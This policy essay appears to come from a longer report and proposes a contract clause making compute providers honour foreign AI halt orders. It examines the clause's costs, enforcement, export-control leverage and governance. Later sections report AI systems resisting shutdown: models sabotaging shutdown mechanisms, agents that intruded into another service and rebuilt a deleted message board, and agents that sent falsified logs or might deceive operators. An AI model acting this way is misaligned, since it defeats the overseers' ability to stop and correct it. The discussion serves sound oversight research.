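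flyingpenguin's *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers*, a post on a personal blog, calls the pledge hollow. It separates warrants that compel Microsoft to hand over data from sanctions orders that compel it to cut off a customer, and objects that the pledge covers only cutoffs. For a halt order the cutoff is what matters, but Microsoft has not promised to keep the service running while it litigates. Anthropic disputed the June order and still withdrew its models the same evening, as Microsoft might also have to do.

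Microsoft's fallback plan has a similar gap. It will store copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court requires it to suspend services. The June order came from a government department, and no court ruled on it. If Microsoft obeyed a similar order immediately and contested it later, the published commitment would not clearly entitle its partners to take over in the meantime.

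The promise concerns the suspension of "cloud operations in Europe", so it may also not apply to an order against a single AI model. Microsoft hosted more than 1,800 models in April 2025 and, according to ITPro, roughly 11,000 a year later. Removing one would leave the cloud running. An order to close a data centre, or perhaps to cut off a government's whole account, would fit the wording much better.

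Where the promise applies, it has no exception for safety, so Microsoft would have to contest an order to stop a dangerous system just as it would contest a sanction. Read literally, the promise also covers orders from European governments, although Microsoft said it would comply with European law. If Microsoft accepted a halt-recognition clause in the same contract, one term would require it to carry out a foreign halt order and the other would require it to contest that order in court. The parties would need to exempt recognised halt orders from the duty to litigate, or allow litigation only after the system had stopped.

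Some European customers want more than a promise to challenge government orders in court, and cloud companies sell them "sovereign cloud" services that place data, staff or control of the service under local authority. Microsoft's options range from extra controls in its ordinary data centres to private clouds and separate clouds run by national partners. In France, Capgemini and Orange formed Bleu to offer Microsoft's cloud services under French control. In Germany, SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud is building a platform for public bodies in German data centres with German staff. Microsoft also offers encryption that prevents it from reading customers' data. Such encryption would make it harder for any provider to find a particular AI model.

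These arrangements change which government can stop a system. French officials could order Bleu to shut down a model if French law gave them the power. American officials could tell Microsoft to withhold updates and support, but they would need French help or Bleu's advance consent to stop a model quickly. Customers choose such a service partly to avoid orders from Washington, so Bleu would have a strong commercial reason to refuse consent.

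## A clause recognising foreign AI halt orders, drafted and tested

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that cloud providers, funds and insurers supply compute, money and insurance only to AI developers that accept independent supervision. The supervisor could stop certain actions, such as a very large training run. The scheme would start with contracts, and legislation would follow. The paper points out that American bank supervision developed in the same order. Before the country had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined its member banks and suspended or expelled those that failed. The paper accepts that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move its work to a country the contract does not reach.

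Cloud companies can already cut off a customer. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates account suspensions, limits on a customer's processors and refusals to run unlicensed models as deployable today, and controls built into chips as largely theoretical. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious "Compute Pause Button" that would use chip registries, checks on buyers and hardware limits to block training runs above a set amount of computation. They acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready and do not assume that governments have the will to use it.

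A halt-recognition clause would need foreign authorities with the power to issue orders worth recognising, but it would not need new chips or a global regime.

### The draft clause

The following illustrative clause is in plain words, and no provider or government has adopted it. "Provider" means the compute provider, and "customer" means the company that rents the processors. The first part follows the bail-in recognition clause.

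| Part 1 | The provider and the customer agree that: |
|---|---|
| Listed authorities | They will recognise halt orders from the authorities in an annex, one for each country. A country qualifies only if its law gives that authority power to order a stop, allows a prompt appeal, treats local and foreign companies alike, and provides compensation for unjustified orders. |
| Trigger | The authority must explain in writing why it believes that the system has caused serious harm or is about to, or that the people responsible for it have lost control. |
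| Scope | The order must identify the system by model, account or hardware. The provider will stop training, running and access to that system on all the hardware it controls, and will disrupt other work as little as possible. |
| Notice | The provider will first confirm through a channel agreed in advance that the order is genuine. Within two hours of doing so, it will stop the system, notify the customer and report back to the authority. |
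| Preservation | The provider will keep the model weights, logs and customer's data, disconnected from any network, until the stop ends. It will not give them to the authority unless the law of the place where it keeps them requires this. |
| Duration | The stop lasts up to 72 hours. The authority can extend it to 30 days in total by giving fresh reasons. A longer stop needs an order under the law of the country where the hardware is. |
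| Restart | The order must state what the customer has to do before the system can run again. The provider will restore service when the authority confirms that the customer has done it, or when the order expires. |
| Enforcement | A listed authority can enforce Part 1 in court as if it had signed the contract. |
| Local law | The provider need not do anything that is illegal where the hardware is. |

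The second part follows the ISDA protocols.

| Part 2 | The provider and the customer agree that: |
|---|---|
| Claims | Neither will terminate the contract, declare a default or claim damages because of the stop. Both keep rights that have another cause, such as unpaid bills for earlier service. |
| Fees | The customer will pay the full fee for the first 72 hours and half the fee after that. |
| End date | If the system still cannot run after 30 days, either side may end the affected order for processors without penalty. |
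| Opt-out | If a listed country widens its halt power or weakens its safeguards, either side may stop recognising its orders on 90 days' notice. Orders issued before the notice expires still count. |

Several of these terms come from legislative proposals. Perez would require an emergency order to state its reasons, expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary, and set conditions for resumption. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend. This would protect customers better than the draft, which lets the issuing authority extend its own order, but they note that the body does not yet exist.

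The preservation and reporting terms come from the AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. Congress. A company under an order would have to save the weights and telemetry (the system's operating records), tell its users how the order might affect them and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check compliance by audit or on-site inspection. The draft clause omits inspection because officials generally need a host country's permission to work on its territory. The bill would also allow milder measures, such as slowing a model's output or reducing its share of processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Adding these measures to the clause might make authorities more willing to use it.

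The 90-day notice period prevents a provider from opting out as soon as it expects an order. An opt-out right like the one in the ISDA protocols would have allowed this.

### Which orders would qualify

The June 2026 US order against Anthropic's models would have failed several of these conditions, because it had no end date, singled out foreign nationals and, as far as published accounts show, set no conditions for lifting the ban. The clause would therefore not have required a provider that had signed it to act on the order.

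Few countries could supply an authority for the annex. In a survey of AI laws, Perez finds that Vietnam's, in force since March 2026, is the most complete in assigning responsibility for a stop. After a serious incident, the competent agencies can require a temporary suspension. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can call for an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. The annex would have to name a single South Korean agency, since a provider cannot keep verified channels to all of them. The European Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but it cannot order a running system to stop. Chinese regulators can suspend a service, but mainly to control content, which would not meet the draft's trigger.

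Perez found no instrument in force that covers the servers, processors or electricity on which an AI system depends. The clause would partly fill this gap, because the foreign authority would need power only over the system itself, and the provider's promise would extend the effect of that power to the machines. But the United States, where many leading developers are based, could not join the annex until Congress created a suitable power.

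### The cost of a stop

Suppose a developer in country A rents 30,000 processors from a provider in country B, at $2.50 an hour for each processor.

hourly fee = 30,000 × $2.50 = $75,000

fee for 72 hours = $75,000 × 72 = $5.4 million

fee for 30 days = $75,000 × 720 = $54 million

Country A's authority concludes that the developer has lost control of an AI agent running on the cluster. The developer disagrees and refuses to stop it. At 9 a.m. on Monday the authority sends an order to the provider, which calls back on the agreed channel and confirms at 9.30 a.m. that the order is genuine. The provider must stop the agent by 11.30 a.m. If it stops the agent at 11 a.m., the stop ends at 11 a.m. on Thursday unless the authority extends it.

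| | 72-hour stop | 30-day stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fees at the contract rate | $5.4 million | $54 million |
| Customer pays | $5.4 million | $29.7 million |
| Provider goes without | Nothing | $24.3 million |
| Country A owes for fees if the order was unjustified | $5.4 million | $54 million |

For the longer stop, the customer pays $5.4 million for the first three days and half of the remaining $48.6 million. The table leaves out any income the provider might earn by renting the processors to someone else during the stop. The provider could reduce its loss this way, because the clause requires it to preserve the data but not the machines. The developer's losses could be much larger than the fees, for example if a competitor releases a similar product during those 30 days.

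Bank resolution is a good model for this arrangement only if all of the following are true:

- Someone can make the provider carry out the order.
- The contract can survive the interruption.
- The provider controls the hardware on which the system runs.
- The authority can find the system and act in time.
- Money can repair most of the damage from a mistaken order.
- The system cannot prevent the provider from stopping it.

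### Making the provider act

A bail-in clause works as a defence, so nobody has to force anyone to do anything.

The halt-recognition clause is just as useful to a provider that wants to obey a halt order, because it gives the provider a defence if the developer sues for breach of contract. Without that defence, a provider that expected a lawsuit might refuse.

But the provider may prefer to keep earning $1.8 million a day, and the developer also wants the system to run. Both would then be content to ignore the clause, and neither would sue. Even if the developer did sue, it could recover almost nothing, because damages compensate for loss and the provider's failure to comply would have caused it none.

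The draft therefore lets the authority sue. Since 1999, English law has let the parties to a contract give an outsider the right to sue, and New York law protects outsiders whom the parties intended to benefit. In England, once the outsider has told the parties that it accepts the right, they generally need its consent to remove it. An authority should accept in writing when it joins the annex, so that the provider and customer cannot later delete the term without its consent.

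The authority could still lose, because English courts, like many others, traditionally refuse to enforce another state's penal, tax or other public laws. Country A would argue that it was enforcing a private promise, but a judge might see the lawsuit as an attempt to enforce the halt order itself. A bail-in clause largely avoids this problem because the bank is the party relying on it, and only as a defence against a claim.

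Damages would be of little use to the authority, so it would need an injunction, a court order that the provider must obey or face punishment. Courts can grant one within hours in an emergency, but the provider could dispute whether the halt order met the trigger. A state that sues in a foreign court usually loses its immunity from closely related counterclaims, so the developer might claim compensation in the same case. That would be fairer to the developer but might deter the authority from suing.

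Legislation can use a simpler remedy, a daily fine. At the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum rate, a company that defied a halt order for three days could be fined $60 million, compared with $5.4 million in fees from the cluster. A contract could also set a daily sum payable to the authority, but courts in many countries refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the interest it protects.

A technical change might remove the need to sue. Perez discusses proposals for processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation. The authority could then halt a system by withholding renewal, and the provider would have to act to keep it running. This would bring a halt closer to a bail-in, in which the authority's decision takes effect unless someone overturns it. But whoever controlled the renewals could shut down a foreign data centre at will,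 which many host countries would probably not accept.

### Interrupting the contract

The ISDA protocols suspend termination rights only while the other side keeps performing, but Part 2 of the draft requires the customer to stay in a contract while receiving no service. The draft clause also allows the interruption to last 30 days, whereas the payment freeze that ISDA opposed in the EU could have lasted 12 days in a row when combined with the existing stay.

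A defender of the clause could reply that waiting is less dangerous for a developer than for a derivatives trader, because market prices can turn against the trader within hours, whereas the developer can resume a training run from saved weights. This is a fair answer for training, but it is less convincing for a service already on sale, whose users can move to a competitor the same day and may not return.

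The developer also cannot reduce its loss by renting processors elsewhere to run the same system, because that would defeat the purpose of the order. A firm whose swap ends, by contrast, can look for a replacement trade with another bank. The division of fees therefore matters more than the comparable terms in a bank protocol, and the draft's division is only one possibility.

The provider's lenders are a further difficulty, because Part 2 does not bind them. Suppose the provider's monthly loan payment is two-thirds of its usual fees from the cluster:

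loan payment = 2/3 × $54 million = $36 million

shortfall = $36 million − $29.7 million = $6.3 million

The provider would still have running costs, and its lenders could declare a default even though its customer could not, so the lenders would need to sign a matching term. Alternatively, country A could pay the provider's fees during the stop and recover the money from the developer if a court later upheld the order. Most governments could afford the $54 million, and the provider would have less reason to resist. But if the developer went bankrupt, taxpayers would bear the cost of stopping a private company's dangerous system.

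### Hardware outside the contract

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, examines what American authorities could do if an AI system escaped its operators' control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut off the system's electricity. It arranges the possible responses in six steps, from the most precise to the most disruptive. The last column of the table applies the draft clause to each step.

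| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail | What the clause adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | Nothing |
| 2. Disconnect from networks and revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that no human knows about | A duty to close the accounts that the provider controls |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines | A duty to stop copies on machines whose providers have signed |
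| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Advance consent, and a defence against the customer |
| 5. Force network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges, data centre operators | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable | Little, unless every carrier signs |
| 6. Disconnect from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad | Almost nothing |

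The clause would help most at the fourth step. Colgan and colleagues describe a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a shared data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends the firm falsified logs. The original model's developer controls neither the agent nor the hardware. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic way to shut down such a system if private firms will not act voluntarily. If the data centre's operator had signed the clause, a listed authority could approach it directly, and the operator could stop the agent without waiting for a judge if its only concern was being sued by the firm.

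A developer that owns its data centre has no provider to sign the clause. The authority would have to rely on the developer's internet carriers or electricity supplier, at the fifth and sixth steps. Colgan and colleagues report that on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. An authority also can't expect many companies to cooperate without legal compulsion. Perez cites the effort to contain Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008, in which software companies, domain registries and internet providers cooperated voluntarily. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The premise therefore fails for self-owned data centres, and only the country where the building stands can reliably order a halt.

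Copied weights are harder still, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a copy are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained the original. An annex signed by a handful of large cloud companies might cover many of the biggest training clusters and still miss a stolen copy at a small provider. Training is also becoming easier to spread out. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, but the trend means a developer could split a job among providers, including some that had not signed.

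The clause could deal with resale more easily. If the provider rents the 30,000 processors to a reseller that rents some to the developer, the developer has made no promise to the provider. Each reseller would have to put the same clause in its own contracts and keep a record of who uses which machines. Otherwise the provider might have to stop all 30,000 processors to reach one customer, and the reseller would face claims from its other customers. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when they trained large models. Such records would help an authority address its order to the right company.

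A customer can also avoid the clause by choosing a provider that doesn't use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues face the same problem with their proposed stop on training and release. It would take effect only when a set number of developers had signed, like a treaty that needs enough countries to ratify it. This protects the first company to sign, but the agreement doesn't bind companies that never sign.

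### Finding the system in time

Two hours is a realistic limit for halting an account the provider can identify, once it has verified the order. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in less than five hours. Finding the right system and deciding to act may take much longer.

In July 2026, Hugging Face stopped an intrusion into its systems by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Even with a perfect halt-recognition clause, a foreign authority would not have known which provider to contact during those four days. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic as early as May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

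A bank authority seldom has this problem. It knows which bank is failing, usually has a resolution plan for it, and can announce its measures when markets are closed. An AI system has no such closing hours. Colgan and colleagues caution that if an agent can move to other computers faster than officials can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work. The same applies to a contractual stop.

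The clause is better suited to a slower case, in which a developer openly refuses to stop a system that officials have already located. It could also save time if governments and providers practised using it. The provider could test the verification channel each quarter, and the authority could keep a list of companies that host the most capable models. But the list would need its own legal basis, because providers often promise their customers confidentiality.

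### Mistaken and false orders

Like the Key Attributes, the draft clause relies on compensation, since it lists only countries that pay for unjustified orders. The fees for the cluster are easy to calculate and come to at most $54 million. The value of a delayed product is much more speculative, and a government might dispute it for years.

Compensation also does not reach everyone. A hospital that uses the developer's system to prioritise patients has no contract with the provider and no claim under the clause. An abrupt stop could injure people before anyone reviewed the order. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service if an AI system stopped. A halt authority could ask the provider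 to move such users to an older model before switching off the new one, but the draft's two-hour limit leaves little time for this.

The 72-hour limit reduces the harm from a mistaken halt, and requiring fresh reasons makes it harder to extend a halt based on a weak case. But the limit also means that the provider must restart a dangerous system if officials miss the deadline. When a stay ends in bank resolution, counterparties regain their rights, whereas the end of an AI halt could restore access to a system that nobody had repaired. One remedy would be to continue the halt automatically while a court or an independent reviewer considers the authority's request for an extension.

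The provider must also guard against impostors, since a rival or a criminal could use a forged order to shut down a cluster. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. A provider with human staff and a verified channel would be harder to fool. Banks have experience with this kind of control, but a new halt authority would have to set up a verified channel with foreign data centres before its first emergency.

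### A system that resists

An AI system might itself interfere with a halt, whereas a bank can resist resolution only through people, whom the law can punish. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. They did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

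The experiment used artificial situations, and models often suspect that they are in a test. Perez cites another study, which used realistic and harmless scenarios, where models resisted shutdown in about 16 percent of cases, one of the lowest rates among the types of misbehaviour tested. Of the 1,213 reported incidents in Perez's own data, only two involved a system that resisted interruption.

A compute provider has an advantage here because its controls are outside the model. As Perez explains, a model's output has no effect until ordinary software carries it out, so the provider can close an account or cut a connection whatever the model writes. In the example, the developer's agent could object to the order but could not keep the processors running by refusing.

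This advantage disappears if the agent has gained access to the provider's own systems. Colgan and colleagues suggest that a capable system might take over the software that would carry out the shutdown, show its operators false readings, or deceive and coerce the people responsible. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI rebuilt a service its agents had been using and deleted the message board they had set up there. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents created another within days of evaluations restarting. A provider should therefore confirm a stop by means the system cannot alter, such as having a technician read the electricity meter for the racks.

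The agent's program may also run on a different company's servers from the model. If the provider in country B stops the model, instructions the model has already issued can still take effect elsewhere, and the program may be able to switch to another model. An authority would then need to send orders to several providers at once, and each would need to have signed the clause. Even a complete stop would not recall messages the agent had sent or reverse payments it had made.

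## Who could require compute providers to accept the clause

Most investment funds accepted resolution stays only after regulators barred the largest banks from trading with firms that refused. The regulators could do this because they already supervised the banks. Compute providers have no common supervisor, and a provider that adopted a halt-recognition clause on its own would risk losing customers to competitors without it. A government that wanted the clause in general use would have to make it a condition of something providers need, such as chips, permission to operate, large customers or loans.

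### Export licences for advanced chips

The US government's strongest leverage is its control over chips. Its export rules cover advanced American processors abroad, even after a foreign company has built them into its own servers. Since 19 November 2026, an interim rule has also covered foreign data centres that rent out computing power to certain customers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, the rule aims to stop companies from evading existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

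Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that sells a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips:

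12,000,000 ÷ 750 = 16,000 units per chip

A cluster of 30,000 H100s would be 40 times over the limit. An operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres.

Much of the enforcement falls to suppliers, as it fell to banks under the stay rules. A client memo from the American law firm Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), explains that a supplier must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must also warn the buyer in writing that a later change of use may need permission. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can therefore come under the rule if their owner takes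 on a large Chinese customer. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule shows how an export control can change private contracts, though it has nothing to do with halting dangerous AI systems. Katten advises data-centre owners to ban restricted use and resale in their customer contracts and to reserve rights to audit, suspend and terminate. BIS could go further and grant licences only to data centres that put a halt-recognition clause in their larger contracts. It has already used licences to regulate how a foreign buyer runs its machines. Under conditions for chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

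Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will review data-centre applications case by case and has not published its criteria. Officials could therefore add a condition, although they would have to justify it on grounds of national security or foreign policy. A clause that helped the United States stop an American model abroad would be easier to justify on those grounds than one that helped Japan stop a model in Brazil.

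The bigger limitation is geographic. Exporters need a licence for any buyer in about 45 countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS added in November. In those five, buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The United Arab Emirates has its own list of approved buyers, and BIS presumes that it will approve most other applications. A data centre in Frankfurt with ordinary European customers needs no licence, so BIS would have no licence to attach the condition to.

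An earlier American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have reached much further by creating a worldwide licensing system that ranked countries in tiers. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records that the November rule formally repealed it, along with its programme for approving data centres in advance. That programme would have been a natural place for a contract condition.

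### Rules on remote access

Using someone else's computer over the internet does not clearly count as an export, which is one reason lawyers questioned the June order against Anthropic. The November rule avoids the problem by regulating the hardware. If a data centre starts selling a large amount of computing power to a restricted company, BIS treats this as a transfer of the chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier arrangements of this kind "contestable".

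A duty to obey foreign halt orders would be less closely tied to the movement of chips, and would be legally safer with a new statute behind it. Congress has been considering a bill on remote access, but the measures closest to passing in early December 2026 would instead limit China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had agreed to attach these measures, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, to the annual defence bill, which was not yet law. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports them, said that any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing which country it is in. Tags could help officials find the hardware running a halted system, but the data centre would still need a legal reason to switch it off.

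The next Congress may do more. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. It adds that the new majority's plans are unclear. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI, to protect their own committees' powers.

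### Licences to operate a data centre

The country where a data centre stands can make the clause a condition of operating there, without needing control over chips, and enforce it by withdrawing permission or sending inspectors. This would apply to a European data centre that the American export rules don't cover, and to a developer that owns its data centre.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would require a licence for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 calculations a second. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 in a number format common in AI training, so the threshold is about 100 chips, far below the one in the American export rule. Licensed operators would have to identify their customers and track their hardware. A safety board could order a model or application to be shut down.

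A threshold of 100 chips would cover many companies that pose no unusual danger, but a higher one would miss sites large enough to run a stolen copy of a model. Banking regulators didn't face this choice, because they could start with the largest banks and add other firms by size over several years.

Most licensing schemes of this kind are still proposals. Malaysia has taken a smaller step. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

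A country that passed a licensing law could require data centres to carry out foreign halt orders that its own authorities had recognised. This would be statutory recognition, as in the UK's Banking Act. The clause would still be useful in contracts governed by another country's law, because a judge there might ignore the licence condition.

### Government purchasing

A government can also ask for the clause as a customer. It usually needs no new law to do this in its own contracts, but the clause would then cover only the government's own computing. To influence a provider's other business, it would have to refuse to buy from companies that do not use the clause with all their customers.

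The United States has a similar rule in Section 889 of its defence authorisation act for 2019, which bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. A comparable rule on halt orders would probably also need a statute.

The largest American cloud companies sell to many governments and would find such a rule hard to ignore. A smaller company that rents chips only to AI developers could give up government business at little cost. European governments would also have to reconcile the clause with promises, such as Microsoft's, to contest any order to suspend their cloud services.

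### Chip makers, lenders and insurers

Private companies could ask for the clause without any change in the law. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could put it in its sales contracts, and the November rule already gives the company reason to ask foreign data centres about their customers. But Nvidia earns more when data centres stay busy, and it has fought restrictions on its sales, leading a lobbying effort in 2025 against the Gain AI Act, a bill to give American buyers first claim on its chips. Several chip makers might also break competition law if they required the clause jointly.

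Lenders are better placed to require the clause, since providers depend on their loans. Katten recommends that lenders to data centres check compliance with export controls and treat breaches as possible defaults. They could ask for a halt-recognition clause in the same way, but a halt would threaten repayment of their loans. If lenders treated every government order as a default, providers would be more reluctant to obey one.

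Bank regulators could overrule that reluctance by telling the largest banks not to finance big data centres unless the customer contracts contained the clause. This would be the closest equivalent to the stay rules, with lending in place of derivatives trading. Regulators would have to justify it legally as protecting the safety of the banks or the financial system. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, has warned that the growing investments of AI companies and large cloud providers in one another could spread losses across markets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). His warning supports monitoring the loans, but regulators would need a further argument for telling borrowers when to switch off a customer's system. Providers could also turn to private credit funds, which bank regulators do not supervise.

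Rosenbacke and colleagues would also enlist insurers, who could charge a provider less for liability cover if it had a tested way to stop a customer's system. Insurers would have the most influence over smaller providers, because the largest companies can often bear their own losses.

### How few companies would have to sign

The 2014 and 2015 stay protocols began with 18 and 21 banks. Fewer companies control the computing power needed to train the largest models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that international rules could focus on five to ten companies because few others could afford the machines. If that range still holds, a first group of signatories would be between a quarter and just over half the size of the 2014 group.

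The range is rough. Belfield wrote before the spending of 2025 and 2026, and counted the companies that would need regulating, some of which use their own machines and rent little to others. Governments have only begun to consider chip registries, so outsiders must infer who owns the chips from company announcements, satellite images and sales figures.

Belfield also compares the chip industry with nuclear technology. The nuclear-related goods controlled by an international group of supplier countries each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. The comparison supports controls at the point of sale, but Belfield accepts that the case weakens if better algorithms or training across many sites reduce the need for huge clusters.

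Computing power is distributed just as unequally among countries. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) cites a 2025 finding by the research group Epoch AI that the United States hosts most of the world's AI supercomputers, with China second. The table compares this with the position of the banks.

| | First stay protocol | Halt-recognition clause |
|---|---|---|
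| Companies needed at the start | 18 banks | Perhaps 5 to 10 |
| Authorities asking for it | Four or five countries, together | None |
| Where the companies are | United States, Europe and Japan | Mostly United States, then China |
| Contracts between the companies themselves | Thousands of trades | Few, since most customers are developers |
| What the first group would miss | Investment funds and smaller firms | Smaller sites that could run a copied model |

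Because the providers are mostly American, the clause would mainly ask American companies to accept orders from foreign authorities. American export rules instead put duties on data centres abroad. These rules are the most developed means of requiring acceptance, but they are weakest against the companies whose signatures would matter most, and only the United States could easily compel those companies to sign. In banking, several countries had large banks of their own and hosted one another's, so each gained from recognising the others' stays. Most countries that might issue an AI halt order have no leading provider whose compliance they could offer in return.

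### Who would write the text and keep the list

In banking, the FSB set the goal, and ISDA wrote the contract, including its list of approved countries. No one yet does any of this for AI halt orders.

The FSB has begun to pay attention to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. On 31 August 2026 it published a letter from Bailey to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. "The risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders," he wrote (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). His most immediate concern was that such models could make cyberattacks faster, larger and cheaper. He added that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models (Seers, 2026, *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB*), and he wanted safe release "on a global basis" to be a priority.

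The plans of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) are narrower than its chair's concerns. *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) commits it only to considering steps "within its mandate and expertise". InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026), a Greek news report on the chair's letter, describes work on how financial firms can use the models safely for cyber defence and recover from severe disruption. In October the FSB sent the G20 its final recommendations on responsible adoption of AI. Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026) reports that the FSB expects safe adoption across the financial system to remain an important part of its work in 2027. None of this work deals with stopping a model or recognising another country's order.

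The FSB would bring useful experience and a membership that includes both the United States and China. But its members are finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, and few of them have any power over a data centre. The FSB could more credibly set standards for the financial side of a halt, such as how banks keep working when a model they use is shut off, or how lenders treat a provider that has obeyed a halt order.

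An industry group might draft the contract, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Its members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also rent out processors. The group would need to involve smaller providers, customers and lenders early, to avoid the complaint that investment funds made about the bank protocols. Regulators would also need to take part, as they did for ISDA's text, because the largest providers would benefit from weak terms.

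It is up to governments to choose the authorities whose orders count. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, and these belong to an international network. Chatham House, the British policy institute that published the paper by Wilkinson and colleagues, wants governments to give the institutes a formal role in crises. It also recommends emergency powers with predefined triggers and court review, and teams of technical experts from allied countries that could respond together. The clause's annex could list an institute with such powers as its country's authority, but most institutes were set up for research and testing.

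Belfield proposes a more ambitious institution, an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would grow out of the network of institutes, set standards for national regulation and check compliance. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. If such an agency existed, it could also decide which halt authorities met the clause's conditions, and the chip agreement would give countries a reason to qualify. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build.

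More immediately, Chatham House suggests preparing agreements that governments can adopt when a crisis makes them willing. It cites an American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (a group of greenhouse gases) that was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Such a draft needs a settled scope, parts that countries can adapt, and existing bodies that can enforce it. A halt-recognition clause could be written and tested in this way, with the annex left empty until countries have suitable powers. Chatham House also suggests extending the FSB's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, a much smaller task than coordinating halt orders in general.

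China could take part by acting on warnings from the United States. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Neither government is likely to let the other give binding orders to its companies, but an American official could use the channel to warn China that a dangerous AI system was running on a Chinese server. Chinese officials could then stop it under their own law, as a host authority can use its own powers to support a foreign bank resolution.

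### The case against making it compulsory

Allied governments have good reason to distrust a requirement from Washington. They had protested against the Diffusion Rule before the June order cut off their users. If BIS made the clause a condition of buying chips, they would see an American attempt to control data centres on their soil. They could respond by favouring other suppliers or paying more for sovereign clouds, which would reduce American leverage.

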